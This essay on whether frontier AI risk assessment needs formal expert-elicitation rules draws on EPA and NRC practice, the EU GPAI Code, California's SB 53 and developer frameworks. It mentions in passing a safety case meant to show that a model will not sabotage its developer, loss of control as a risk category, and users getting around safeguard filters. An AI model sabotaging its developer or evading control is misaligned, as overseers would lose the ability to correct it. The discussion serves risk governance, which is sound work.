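# Does Frontier AI Risk Assessment Need Formal Rules for Expert Elicitation?

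## What expert elicitation is, and the argument for rules on it

Expert elicitation is a structured process for obtaining experts' judgments about an uncertain quantity, usually as probabilities, with a record of how the experts reached them. It came out of decision theory in the 1950s, and government agencies adopted it for questions they had to settle before they had the data. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used it since the late 1970s, mostly to estimate the harm from air pollution, according to its *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has the longest experience of any federal agency, has used it for reactor accidents and for leaks from buried waste.

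Several agencies have since written guidance on when and how to run an expert elicitation. Nobody has written an equivalent for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Yet the developers and regulators of these models face similar questions: how likely a catastrophe is, when a dangerous capability will arrive, and how much a model would help someone trying to build a weapon. The case for writing such guidance depends on what elicitation is, what goes wrong without it, and how much force a written rule can have.

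### What counts as elicitation

EPA's task force counts an exercise as an elicitation only if it meets five conditions. The question must have only one possible reading. The organisers must follow a formal protocol, so that every expert goes through the same steps, and must give all the experts the same summary of the evidence. Someone, typically a neutral interviewer, must help each expert turn a judgment into probabilities, and the output must be quantitative.

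The task force uses what it calls the clairvoyance test to check whether a question has only one meaning. A question passes if someone who knew the entire past and future could answer it without asking for clarification. Its example is a homeowner who wants to know how much lead is in the soil "at my home". The clairvoyant cannot answer until the homeowner specifies the top two inches of soil within the property's legal boundaries, excluding paved areas, at today's moisture content, with lead measured in milligrams per kilogram. "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" also fails, because it doesn't specify what counts as a catastrophe, what counts as causing one, or by when.

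The task force also keeps value judgments out of elicitation. It would have experts estimate how likely a model's release is to lead to a mass-casualty attack, but leave elected or appointed decision-makers to decide how much of that risk a society should accept.

An opinion survey resembles an expert elicitation, but it draws a random sample so that the answers represent a population. The organisers of an elicitation choose experts to cover the range of responsible views, regardless of how many people in the field hold each one (Granger Morgan, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*). The share of experts who hold a view is also not the probability that the view is right. The median answer in a survey on AI risk therefore measures opinion in the field, and only indirectly measures the risk.

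In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. Anyone may trade, and traders don't have to give reasons. Each contract needs an event whose outcome people can observe by a set date. Traders couldn't collect on a contract for a catastrophe bad enough to close the market, so its price would be hard to interpret.

A company head who tells an interviewer that the chance of disaster is 10 or 20 percent may well know the subject, but has not defined the event, reviewed a shared body of evidence or recorded the reasoning. Sahlin and colleagues (2024), in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, restate the European Food Safety Authority's definition of elicitation as a process that is "systematic, documented and reviewable", and an interview remark has none of these qualities. Knol, Slottje and colleagues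 (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, also distinguish elicitation for policy from the expert knowledge that courts, industry and the media use, for which they think other procedures and qualifications fit better.

AI evaluators also use the word "elicitation", but they mean drawing out everything a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the techniques. Testers write better prompts, give the model a command line or internet access, pick the best of many answers, or have several copies of the model criticise one another's answers. These techniques can improve a model's performance as much as training it with five to twenty times more compute. A panel on AI risk would want to see the results as evidence, but a protocol for testing models doesn't help with questioning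 people.

### Subjective probability and ranges that are too narrow

A probability can describe a frequency, such as how often a fair coin lands heads. An event that has never happened, or can happen only once, has no frequency to count, so elicitation relies on subjective probability, a person's degree of belief. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan traces the idea back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926 (*Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, 2019). Subjective probabilities are personal but not arbitrary, because they have to obey the laws of probability and, given plenty of evidence on repeated events, should approach the observed frequency.

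Morgan's teaching example is a colleague's drive to the airport in normal midday traffic. Morgan asks for the longest the drive could take, and the colleague answers 45 minutes. Morgan then asks whether it has ever taken longer. The colleague recalls missing a flight after a 60-minute drive, so the maximum goes up to 65. Later the colleague gives a probability of 0.98 that the drive takes less than 60 minutes and 0.65 that it takes more than 40. These answers imply a rough distribution, with a 35% chance that the drive takes up to 40 minutes, a 63% chance that it takes 40 to 60, and a 2% chance that it takes longer. They can also be checked against later answers. If the colleague then said the drive was equally likely to take more or less than 35 minutes, that would contradict the 35% chance of a drive of up to 40 minutes.

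Morgan insists on numerical probabilities because people interpret words such as "likely" differently. When Morgan asked members of a senior EPA advisory committee what "likely" meant, the lowest probabilities they attached to it spanned four orders of magnitude. Some members used "likely" for probabilities that others called "not likely".

The colleague had made the drive many times, but the first answer was still 15 minutes short of a time the drive had already taken. This kind of error is typical. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, so about 90% of the ranges that a well-calibrated expert gives with 90% confidence should contain the true value. EPA's task force reproduces a summary of 21 studies in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure of. The true value should have fallen outside those ranges 2% of the time, but it did so between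 5% and 55% of the time. Ranges meant to capture only half of the true values also tend to be too narrow. The decision researchers Alpert and Raiffa, quoted in the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), found twice as many values outside such ranges as inside.

O'Hagan offers several explanations. People who have already named a best estimate tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. People treated as experts may feel they should sound precise. Small probabilities are also hard to judge. O'Hagan asked participants in a training course to imagine driving a taxi customer to Heathrow, a trip that takes 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes, as if "95%" meant "very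 likely", though O'Hagan notes that this was one small sample.

The size of the problem is open to some doubt. Many of the studies used almanac questions, and researchers may pick facts for these because they are surprising, which would make reasonable ranges look too narrow. Experts who fear blame for a miss may even give ranges that are too wide. These objections apply less to the history of physical constants, because the physicists were working on their own questions. Morgan points out that for more than two decades, the published uncertainty around the recommended speed of light excluded the best value measured since.

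According to EPA's task force, telling people to widen their ranges helps only modestly, and even detailed feedback on past answers made little difference to their ranges. People who have been warned about narrow ranges may also have widened theirs already. So protocol designers focus more on the order and form of the questions.

### The steps of a protocol

In most protocols, the organisers first frame the question and then choose the experts. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification with experts*, report that averages become fairly stable with 5 to 12 people. Below five, one outlier can swing the result, and above twelve, each extra person adds very little. They also report no correlation between credentials or peer recommendation and the quality of a person's judgments under uncertainty, so they advise recruiting people with diverse backgrounds. The organisers then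 gather the evidence in one file, partly because people rely on whatever comes to mind most easily, and train the experts on practice questions.

Experts first make their estimates in private, so that nobody defers to the most senior person in the room. Under the protocol O'Hagan uses, they start with the outer limits of their range. A facilitator then asks them to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside those limits, and anyone who would believe the report should widen the range. Next they give a median, and then the values that divide each half into two equally likely parts.

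Aggregation combines several experts' judgments into one distribution. The organisers can apply a formula, often a plain average, or have the experts talk until they agree. A formula protects the result from domineering personalities and groupthink, but if the experts never meet, they lose the chance to share evidence. Morgan generally prefers not to combine judgments at all. If half of a panel puts a risk at 1% and half at 50%, the average is about 25%, which no member believes. Whatever the organisers choose, they finish by documenting the experts' reasons along with the numbers, so that outsiders can decide whether to rely on them.

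*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols for Healthcare Decision Making* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes the first five of these protocols. The sixth comes from nuclear regulation.

- In Cooke's classical model, experts answer separately, and those who did better on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, get more weight (performance weighting).
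- In the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF), experts estimate privately, discuss their differences with a facilitator, and settle on what a rational, impartial observer would conclude.
- In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous estimates over repeated rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between.
- The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi in which a facilitated discussion separates two rounds of private estimates.
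- The UK Medical Research Council's reference protocol, made for health care, averages individual estimates with equal weights.
- The SSHAC process, named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, is the NRC's structured process for expert assessment, first designed for earthquake hazard.

Nobody knows which elicitation protocol works best because, as O'Hagan explains, a proper trial would need many real experts, assigned at random to different protocols, answering many questions whose answers later became known. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, the study behind the Medical Research Council's protocol, found a lack of empirical evidence for recommendations on almost every choice of method. The evidence therefore doesn't support a rule that prescribes a single protocol for AI. Much less evidence would be needed to justify requiring assessors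 to fix some protocol in advance and keep a full record of how they followed it.

### Three degrees of force

Some guidance is only advisory. An analyst can ignore the EPA task force's white paper without legal consequences because, according to its disclaimer, it gives the task force's opinions, creates no enforceable rights or obligations, and is not official EPA policy.

Guidance has more influence when a regulator announces in advance what it will accept. The NRC issues regulatory guides describing methods that its staff considers acceptable for meeting particular regulations. Applicants may use another method if it gives the commission enough basis for granting the permit or licence, but following a guide makes approval simpler because the staff has already judged the method acceptable. A document outside that series can have the same effect. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert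 Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) describes the agency's 1996 position on elicitation for radioactive waste as "an acceptable procedure" for complying with its disposal regulations.

For the NRC, only laws, regulations, licences and orders are binding. But according to the NRC's *Health Physics Questions and Answers*, the agency commonly writes guidance into the licences of companies that handle radioactive materials, and those companies must then follow it.

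Advance acceptance of methods works only where someone needs approval. A list of acceptable methods is just advice if a developer can release a model without satisfying a regulator about its risk estimates.

### The argument in seven premises

The argument concludes that an agency or standards body should write elicitation guidance for frontier AI, whether or not that guidance is binding. Any one of its seven premises could be false while the others hold, and the effect on the conclusion depends on which one it is. If experts know nothing relevant, there is little to make rules about, but if their estimates go out of date quickly, that would mainly change what the rules require.

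1. Decisions about frontier AI already rest on expert probabilities. If they do not, the guidance would govern a practice that hardly exists. Someone might still write it early, but without urgency and without real cases to learn from.

2. Formal rules have improved or disciplined such judgments elsewhere. "Improved" means that estimates came closer to the truth. "Disciplined" means that organisers had to define their questions and leave a record that outsiders could check. If rules did neither, they would bring only cost and delay. If they did only the latter, the case for AI guidance would have to rest on accountability, with no promise of better numbers.

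3. Experts have knowledge that bears on the AI quantities. Morgan warns that people can know a great deal about a topic and still have little basis for prediction, especially where individual and social behaviour decides the outcome. Soares and colleagues give the infection rate of a new virus as a case where experts may be unable to narrow the range. If AI is like that throughout, a protocol would produce well-documented guesses, and its formality might earn them more trust than they deserve. The right guidance would then be advice not to ask. If experts can answer some AI questions and not others, the drafters would have to sort them.

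4. Organisers can check the quality of the answers. Seed questions are the usual means, and Hanea and colleagues consider validation nearly impossible without them. If AI offers no suitable ones, organisers cannot tell an accurate expert from a confident one, and rules could reach only the procedure.

5. A panel can be both informed and independent. People with a stake in an outcome tend to misjudge it, and the people who know most about unreleased models work for the companies that build them. If no panel can combine the two qualities, organisers must choose between experts with an interest and experts without the facts. Guidance would then have to concentrate on disclosure and on balancing the panel.

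6. The results stay valid long enough to use. EPA's task force describes an elicitation as a snapshot of what the experts knew when they answered. If AI changes faster than organisers can convene a panel and publish its findings, a one-off exercise is wasted effort, and any guidance would need expiry dates or a routine for asking again.

7. Some body is fit to write the rules. It would need to understand both elicitation and AI, keep its distance from the developers, and have enough standing for them to take notice. If no such body exists, the other six premises could all be true and each developer would still choose its own method.

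## Where AI risk rules already call for expert probabilities

Premise 1, that decisions about frontier AI already rest on expert probabilities, is easiest to test in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. A company can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that it complies, though following the code is not conclusive proof. Its Safety and Security chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, came out in July 2025.

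The chapter has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent companies its first formal requests on 24 August.

### What the EU Code requires

Companies that sign the Code sort most risks into tiers, which are levels of capability or risk that trigger specified safeguards when a model reaches them. Under Measure 4.1, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It may also include risk estimates in the definitions, but doesn't have to.

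Measure 1.1(2)(c) contains the clearest requirement for a forecast. Each signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The estimate may be a time range or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and forecasts made together with other providers. The signatory must also state its assumptions and uncertainties. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so someone has to judge the timing from the company's training plans, the trend in test scores and the prospects for research.

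Measure 3.1 covers the information a company gathers from outside its own model. It lists "expert interviews and/or panels" as possible methods, along with literature reviews, incident databases and forecasts of trends such as computing power and energy use. The list is illustrative, so a company doesn't have to convene a panel. A company that does gets no guidance on how many experts to invite, whether any should come from outside, or whether they should write down their own estimates before they talk.

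Under Measures 3.3 and 3.4, the company then models how each risk could lead to harm and estimates the probability and severity of that harm, using "at least state-of-the-art" methods for both steps. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a score such as "moderate", or a cell in a grid such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". People read such words very differently, as Morgan found with "likely". Two companies could both report "unlikely" to the AI Office when one meant one chance in ten and the other one in ten thousand.

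None of these four measures specifies how to obtain the judgments, and the phrase "state-of-the-art" can reasonably be read in two ways. The AI Office could argue that a company which simply asked a few managers for a number has ignored decades of published work on elicitation. The company could reply that nobody has shown which protocol works best, and that the Code's glossary defines "best practice" as whatever providers of these models accept as best. The AI Office could settle the matter by issuing guidance, because companies are to interpret the chapter in line with any guidance it gives.

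The reporting rules require more detail about tests than about judgments. For each relevant test of a model, Measure 7.3 requires the company to report how it ran and scored the test, what tasks the test contained and, where a comparison applies, how the scores compare with human performance. The company must also provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. For a risk estimate, it must provide the estimate and a justification, but it doesn't have to report who made the estimate, how much the people involved disagreed, or how it combined their opinions. Measure 10.1 partly makes up for this by requiring companies to record their key decisions and their reasons for choosing a particular state-of-the-art method, and to show the AI Office these records on request. But the office would have to ask, and a company that never recorded individual estimates couldn't provide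 them.

The Code also requires companies to add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must take account of uncertainty in their assessments, and the Code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example. A company can work out that accuracy only if its past estimates were precise enough to turn out right or wrong. "Unlikely" is not precise enough, and neither is a range of dates with no probability attached. Companies therefore have a reason to keep proper forecasts, even though the reporting rules don't require them.

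The rules could be more detailed, as the European Commission's guidance on related topics shows. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who inside a company answers for systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outsiders who test models. Much the same questions of competence and independence apply to people who estimate probabilities.

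Detailed reporting rules alone may not make assessments comparable. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, found that evaluations are hard to compare across companies because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The Code's reporting duties for evaluations are fairly detailed. Estimates that rest on judgment, with less detailed reporting, are likely to be even harder to compare.

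### A plan to pool the companies' forecasts

The AI Office has considered going further on timelines. On 27 March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce, in which the office and the signatories discuss how to apply the Code, discussed twice-yearly forecasts from the providers, which would be pooled and anonymised. The office promised a concrete approach.

Pooling companies' forecasts anonymously could help, because each company knows its own training plans and little about its rivals', and might be more candid about an early date if its name were not on it, though it might still skew the forecast in its own interest. But a pooled forecast needs a common question, and Measure 1.1(2)(c) doesn't provide one. Companies define their own tiers, and they start from different levels of capability. If one company's next tier is a model that helps a novice make a known pathogen, while another has already passed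 that point and is forecasting a model that helps an expert design a new one, the average of their dates wouldn't be a forecast of either event.

The AI Office could instead name one event for all companies to forecast. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from the evaluation organisation METR for companies that want to follow the Code, contains a usable candidate. A model reaches its cyberattack tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. To pass the EPA task force's clairvoyant test, the definition would also have to specify which challenges to use and how much testers may spend on drawing out the model's abilities. Once the office had set those details, companies could forecast when a model would first reach the tier and later check how accurate they had been.

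Even with a common event, the office would have to decide whose model it was asking about. Suppose ten companies each give a 10% chance that their own next model will cross the line within six months. The average forecast is 10%, but if the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one company crosses the line would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The companies use similar methods and hardware, so the outcomes are not independent and the true figure would be lower, though no less than 10%. A regulator preparing for the first dangerous model needs the chance that at least one company crosses the line, and can't calculate it from an average of forecasts about separate companies.

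A forecast range is also hard to judge without a stated confidence level. If a company forecasts "12 to 24 months" and the model arrives in month 26, the forecast was bad if the company was 95% sure of the range, but unremarkable if it was 50% sure. METR's template avoids this problem by asking for dates at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for each risk, followed by a justification, the underlying assumptions and the main sources of uncertainty. An expert elicitation would produce similar information. METR suggests forecasts and surveys as inputs and lists research on forecasting dangerous capabilities, but the template has no space for who was consulted or how the company combined their answers.

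Anonymity would also give the companies little protection. Only about 5 to 15 companies fall under the chapter, according to an explainer from artificialintelligenceact.eu, so a competitor who knew roughly when each one planned its next release might guess who had given an unusually early date. The office could protect the companies by publishing only the combined distribution, and it could keep the individual forecasts to score later.

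*Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a summary from the civil society project CADE, reports that the AI Office used the 17 July 2026 meeting to present ways to learn about risk from how people use a model after release. According to the summary, the office also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company push capabilities further because a competitor has deployed something potentially unsafe. The office wanted companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. The summary doesn't mention pooled forecasts, but invoking such a clause also requires judgment, since the company must have some view of how much its own model adds to the risk its rival has already created.

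### California and the Seoul commitments

The Code goes further in calling for estimates than California's law or the international commitments do. California's law, SB 53, was signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 29 September 2025. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), certain developers must publish a framework for frontier AI, post a report before making a new frontier model available to others, send catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. According to the legislative digest carried by CalMatters, developers must send the office a summary of any such assessment. The state therefore receives what the developer has produced, regardless of the method used.

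SB 53 was designed this way. An analysis for the California State Assembly described it as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and as much narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, praised it for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures.

One provision could nonetheless give elicitation guidance some force, because it requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If a recognised standards body published guidance on eliciting expert judgments about AI, large developers would presumably have to explain publicly how they were responding to it, even if they chose not to follow it.

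A company's framework needs to contain little about likelihood. For example, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but it gives no probability above which a risk becomes material.

The voluntary commitments that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 follow a similar pattern. Computer Weekly reported that 16 companies promised to assess their models' risks throughout the life cycle, to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they couldn't sufficiently mitigate. More companies have joined since, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government also announced that 27 nations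 would work on shared risk thresholds, including agreement on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. Keeping that promise requires expert judgment about the link between capability and harm, but no one has committed to expressing that judgment as a probability.

### How developers decide that a model has crossed a threshold

OpenAI's framework describes one developer's method in fairly full detail. The company says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It is still working out an approach to a fourth risk, harmful manipulation. It makes these estimates "where appropriate and practicable" using tiers, which describe what a model could do or help someone do. In the public version at least, the probability estimate is therefore a placement on a capability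 scale. The document also gives no timelines for reaching higher tiers, though the Code lets companies publish a summary and send the full framework only to the AI Office.

OpenAI starts with tests that stand in for the capability it worries about, and decides beforehand what scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Low scores can help to rule that out, but a model can score well on these tests and still lack the dangerous capability. The company then looks at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, consultations with specialists, and more expensive tests by outside organisations. The final decision "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

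That judgment has to be applied to loosely worded tiers. OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date helps by stopping the baseline from rising as models improve. But the clairvoyant would still have to ask how much assistance is meaningful. Raising a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2% might be enough, or it might take an increase to 20%. Experts could therefore disagree about whether a model had reached the tier because they disagreed about biology, or only because they interpreted "meaningful" differently.

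Developers often err on the side of caution when they are unsure whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. METR notes that in 2025 the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all put safeguards in place for biological risk because the models might have reached the threshold.

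"Unable to rule out" is a sensible rule, but it depends on an unstated probability. Nobody can exclude a possibility entirely, so a company that applies the rule must regard some chance as small enough to ignore. For example, five assessors might put the chance that a model has reached a tier at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 40%, in a company that would treat anything under 12% as ruled out. The company would keep the model below the tier if it used the median, which is 10%, but would apply the safeguards if it used the mean, which is 14.4%. If the assessors never write down their numbers, nobody will notice that the decision depended on the method of aggregation.

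A developer can also write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. METR's example framework would require a company to write one before internally using a model that can do substantial AI research. It would have to argue that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration in AI capabilities, and both a governance board and an outside organisation would have to approve the argument.

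Like an elicitation protocol, a safety case requires assessors to set out their reasons so that others can challenge them. Someone must still judge how strong those reasons are. If an argument depends on four independent steps all being true, and reviewers are 90% confident in each, they should be only about 66% confident in the conclusion. Reviewers who only mark each step as "well supported" could easily miss how much doubt has built up.

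### The objection that tests do most of the work

A sceptic could accept all this and still think that rules on elicitation would address the wrong problem. The Code requires companies to define tiers by capability and makes risk estimates optional. Anthropic likewise describes a policy of adding safeguards when models reach certain capability thresholds. If a test result triggers the safeguards, then better tests would improve decisions more than better expert panels, and money spent on experts' probabilities might be better spent on the tests.

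Some decisions don't need expert probabilities. A developer doesn't need an expert panel to assess a model that fails even the easy tasks in a well-designed test. A company that has already accepted that its models are past a threshold, and has applied the matching safeguards, gains little from a more precise estimate of whether they are. In both cases, requiring expert probabilities would mostly add delay.

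The objection is weaker for the choice of the thresholds themselves. Testing can show whether a model solves eight-hour hacking challenges half the time, but not whether eight hours is the right threshold. That depends on how likely attackers with such a model are to cause serious damage, and METR warns that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to real-world harm. As one example of how a company might state the overall risk it will accept, METR quotes a limit of a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. To connect that limit with the eight-hour tier, somebody would have to estimate how likely such damage is if a model reaches that tier. At present this estimate can only be an expert judgment, whether or not anyone writes it down as a number.

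Tests also don't measure how well safeguards will work over time. A company can measure how often its testers get past a filter, but the Code expects the company to account for users who will later find ways around the filter and for capabilities that improve after the assessment. No capability test gives the date when a company will reach the next tier, although past results are good evidence for forecasting it.

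Premise 1 therefore holds in a weaker form than its wording suggests. Decisions about frontier AI rest on expert judgment, and the EU Code explicitly requires estimates of probability and timing. But a company can meet much of that requirement with words or loose ranges, and OpenAI's public framework contains no numerical probability of harm. Because giving numbers is not yet an established practice, anyone writing elicitation guidance for AI would first have to decide which judgments need them. The strongest candidates are the forecasts that companies must already provide under Measure 1.1(2)(c) and the threshold decisions that test results leave unsettled.

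## What nuclear regulators require of an expert panel

Nuclear regulators have used numerical expert judgments for decades, so their record is the strongest precedent for premise 2, that formal rules have improved or disciplined such judgments in other fields. Their best-known rules resulted from a disagreement about earthquakes.

### Why two earthquake studies disagreed

The designers of a nuclear plant need to know how often the ground at its site will shake harder than a given level. The evidence is limited, and competent experts read it differently. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, each used experts to estimate these frequencies for the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. At most sites the two studies' mean estimates differed significantly, but their medians differed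 much less.

A few extreme judgments can pull the mean far above the median. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a given level of ground shaking at 1, 1, 2, 2 and 100 in a million. The median is 2 and the mean is about 21. If the last expert had said 4 instead of 100, the median and mean would both be 2.

The NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI sponsored a seven-member committee to work out how to run probabilistic seismic hazard studies. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that results differed for procedural rather than technical reasons. The report's longer explanation is more cautious and names differences in both inputs and procedures as key reasons. The committee did not search the two studies thoroughly for errors, and its diagnosis was informed opinion based mainly on a review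 of past work.

### Separate roles and four levels of effort

Budnitz and colleagues thought that much of the trouble came from confusion about the experts' roles, so they separated three. A proponent argues for a particular technical position. An evaluator weighs all the positions in the field, including those of rivals. An integrator combines the evaluations into one distribution. A seismologist who has built a model of ground motion may defend it as a proponent, but as an evaluator must judge how credible the competing models are.

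In the most elaborate version, panel members first act as evaluators and then advise the integrator on what distribution would represent the whole field. They don't have to agree on the science. The integrator describes where they agree and where they differ, and does not act as a "super-expert" who decides which of them is right.

The NRC calls the goal the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views. The middle of the final distribution should reflect the field's central view, the bulk should cover the views that most specialists find credible, and the tails should cover minority views that are still defensible. But a whole field can be wrong. The committee's method partly guards against this because evaluators judge how credible each hypothesis is and don't simply count its supporters. It offers less protection against a mistaken assumption that the whole field shares,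 which is probably a greater danger in a young field such as AI risk, where researchers have tested fewer of the common assumptions against evidence.

Integrators also have to decide how much weight to give outliers. The committee hoped that enough discussion would make equal weights fair in most cases, but it allowed unequal weights where equal ones would misrepresent the field. Its sponsors welcomed this, because under strict equal weighting a single outlier could drive the result. But it also means an integrator can give little or no weight to a dissenter who is right, which is one reason the process needs a full record and outside reviewers.

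The amount of work depends on how complex and contested the question is. The committee defined four levels, which the NRC summarises roughly as follows.

| Level | Who makes the judgments | Workshops | Peer review in the original scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team of integrators | Limited interaction | Late |
| 2 | A small team that consults outside specialists | None to two | Late |
| 3 | A larger team with a leader, which questions specialists | At least three | Throughout |
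| 4 | A separate panel of evaluators, led by a facilitator who also integrates | At least three | Throughout |

Reviewers who are involved throughout attend the workshops and comment while the organisers can still correct mistakes. They check both the technical work, such as whether the team has overlooked a model, and whether the team is following the process. The NRC warns that reviewers in frequent contact with a project can lose their objectivity, but it now expects this kind of review at all four levels.

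Cost rises with each level, and the 1997 sponsors wanted guidelines partly so that nobody would pay for a bigger study than the decision needed. A Level 3 study of earthquake sources across the central and eastern United States ran from April 2008 to December 2011. It could take that long because earthquake hazard changes slowly. A developer deciding whether to release a model would need a faster study, something closer to Level 1 or 2.

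### How reports that bind nobody gained force

The 1997 committee described its guidance as its opinion on the best current thinking and said other methods were also valid. Its report had no legal force of its own, but the guidance gained some when the NRC incorporated it into other documents.

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.208, issued in 2007, covers how to define the earthquake shaking at a particular site. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), also from the NRC, describes the SSHAC process as an acceptable way to carry out the hazard study that the guide recommends.

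The second route was a direct request. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC formally asked the operators of US nuclear power plants to re-evaluate their earthquake hazard, and it told those in the western states to use a Level 3 study. Operators have a legal duty to answer such requests, and the western operators were now expected to do so using a process that had begun as a committee's opinion.

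In between, the NRC had asked the US Geological Survey what practitioners had learned from the most demanding studies. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, drew on three workshops with about 40 scientists and engineers, including four members of the original committee. They considered interaction among the experts the essential part of the process. They also found that every study had its own problems, so users needed some freedom in interpreting the guidelines. They covered updates to studies for existing plants in a separate report, because the issues were so different from those in studies for new plants.

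Hanks and colleagues expected the practical instructions to keep changing but the broad philosophy to last, and so far they have been right. According to the NRC, the 1997 guidance was general, was based on limited project experience and focused on Level 4. The agency issued more practical instructions for Level 3 in 2012, and in 2018 it added guidance on Levels 1 and 2 and on when to update a study. The first rules for AI would probably need similar revision, which their writers could plan for from the start.

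### General guidance, thirteen years after the request

The earthquake rules did not cover the agency's other uses of expert judgment, such as estimating how often plant operators make mistakes. In 2011 the commissioners who head the NRC told the staff to write guidance to make the use of expert judgment more consistent. The staff reviewed existing guidance, interviewed colleagues about what they needed, and tested a draft in three projects. They released a white paper in 2016 and the final report in November 2024.

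Thirteen years overstates the wait for usable guidance, because the NRC and other organisations were already using the 2016 version. The staff's review also found that existing guidance documents describe essentially the same process, with differences mostly in detail, so anyone writing AI guidance could adapt that process. But the NRC still needed about five years to produce a usable text, even with decades of experience and its own earthquake rules to build on.

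The NRC sets three conditions for an elicitation: there must be a decision to make or a model that supports one, the available information must be sparse or uncertain, and the benefit must justify the cost and time. Even when all three hold, an elicitation may be the wrong choice, for example if there are too few experts to represent the field.

The guidance also warns that elicitation "is not a substitute for data". If people can collect data that would inform the decision, they should do that first and not choose elicitation just to save money. Likewise, if a licence application contains inadequate evidence on a safety system, the reviewer should ask the company for more information rather than fill the gap with judgment. For AI, this would mean that a regulator who lacks test results should ask for the tests before convening a panel.

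Seven principles apply to an elicitation of any size. The panel should represent the technical community. Its members should take responsibility for the result and speak for themselves, not for their employers. They should be free of conflicts of interest as far as practical. They should consider a broad range of data and models, and discuss these before anyone combines their judgments. The process should be structured, and its methods and limits should be openly recorded.

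The ten steps turn these principles into a plan of work.

1. Define the problem, the assumptions behind it and the level of effort.
2. Form the panel. In the trial projects, workshops became less effective with more than six or seven experts giving judgments.
3. Write a project plan with roles, a schedule and checkpoints.
4. Assemble the evidence and give it to every expert.
5. Refine the questions until all the experts understand them in the same way.
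6. Train the experts and try out the procedure on a small scale.
7. Hold one workshop on the evidence alone, and a second at which experts present and defend their judgments.
8. Combine the judgments and let the panel challenge the result, usually at a third workshop.
9. Document the process, the evidence, the individual judgments and the reasons for them.
10. Have independent reviewers follow the work from beginning to end.

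Training on bias should come earlier than its place in the list. The NRC advises giving it before experts see the evidence, because otherwise they may anchor on their first impressions.

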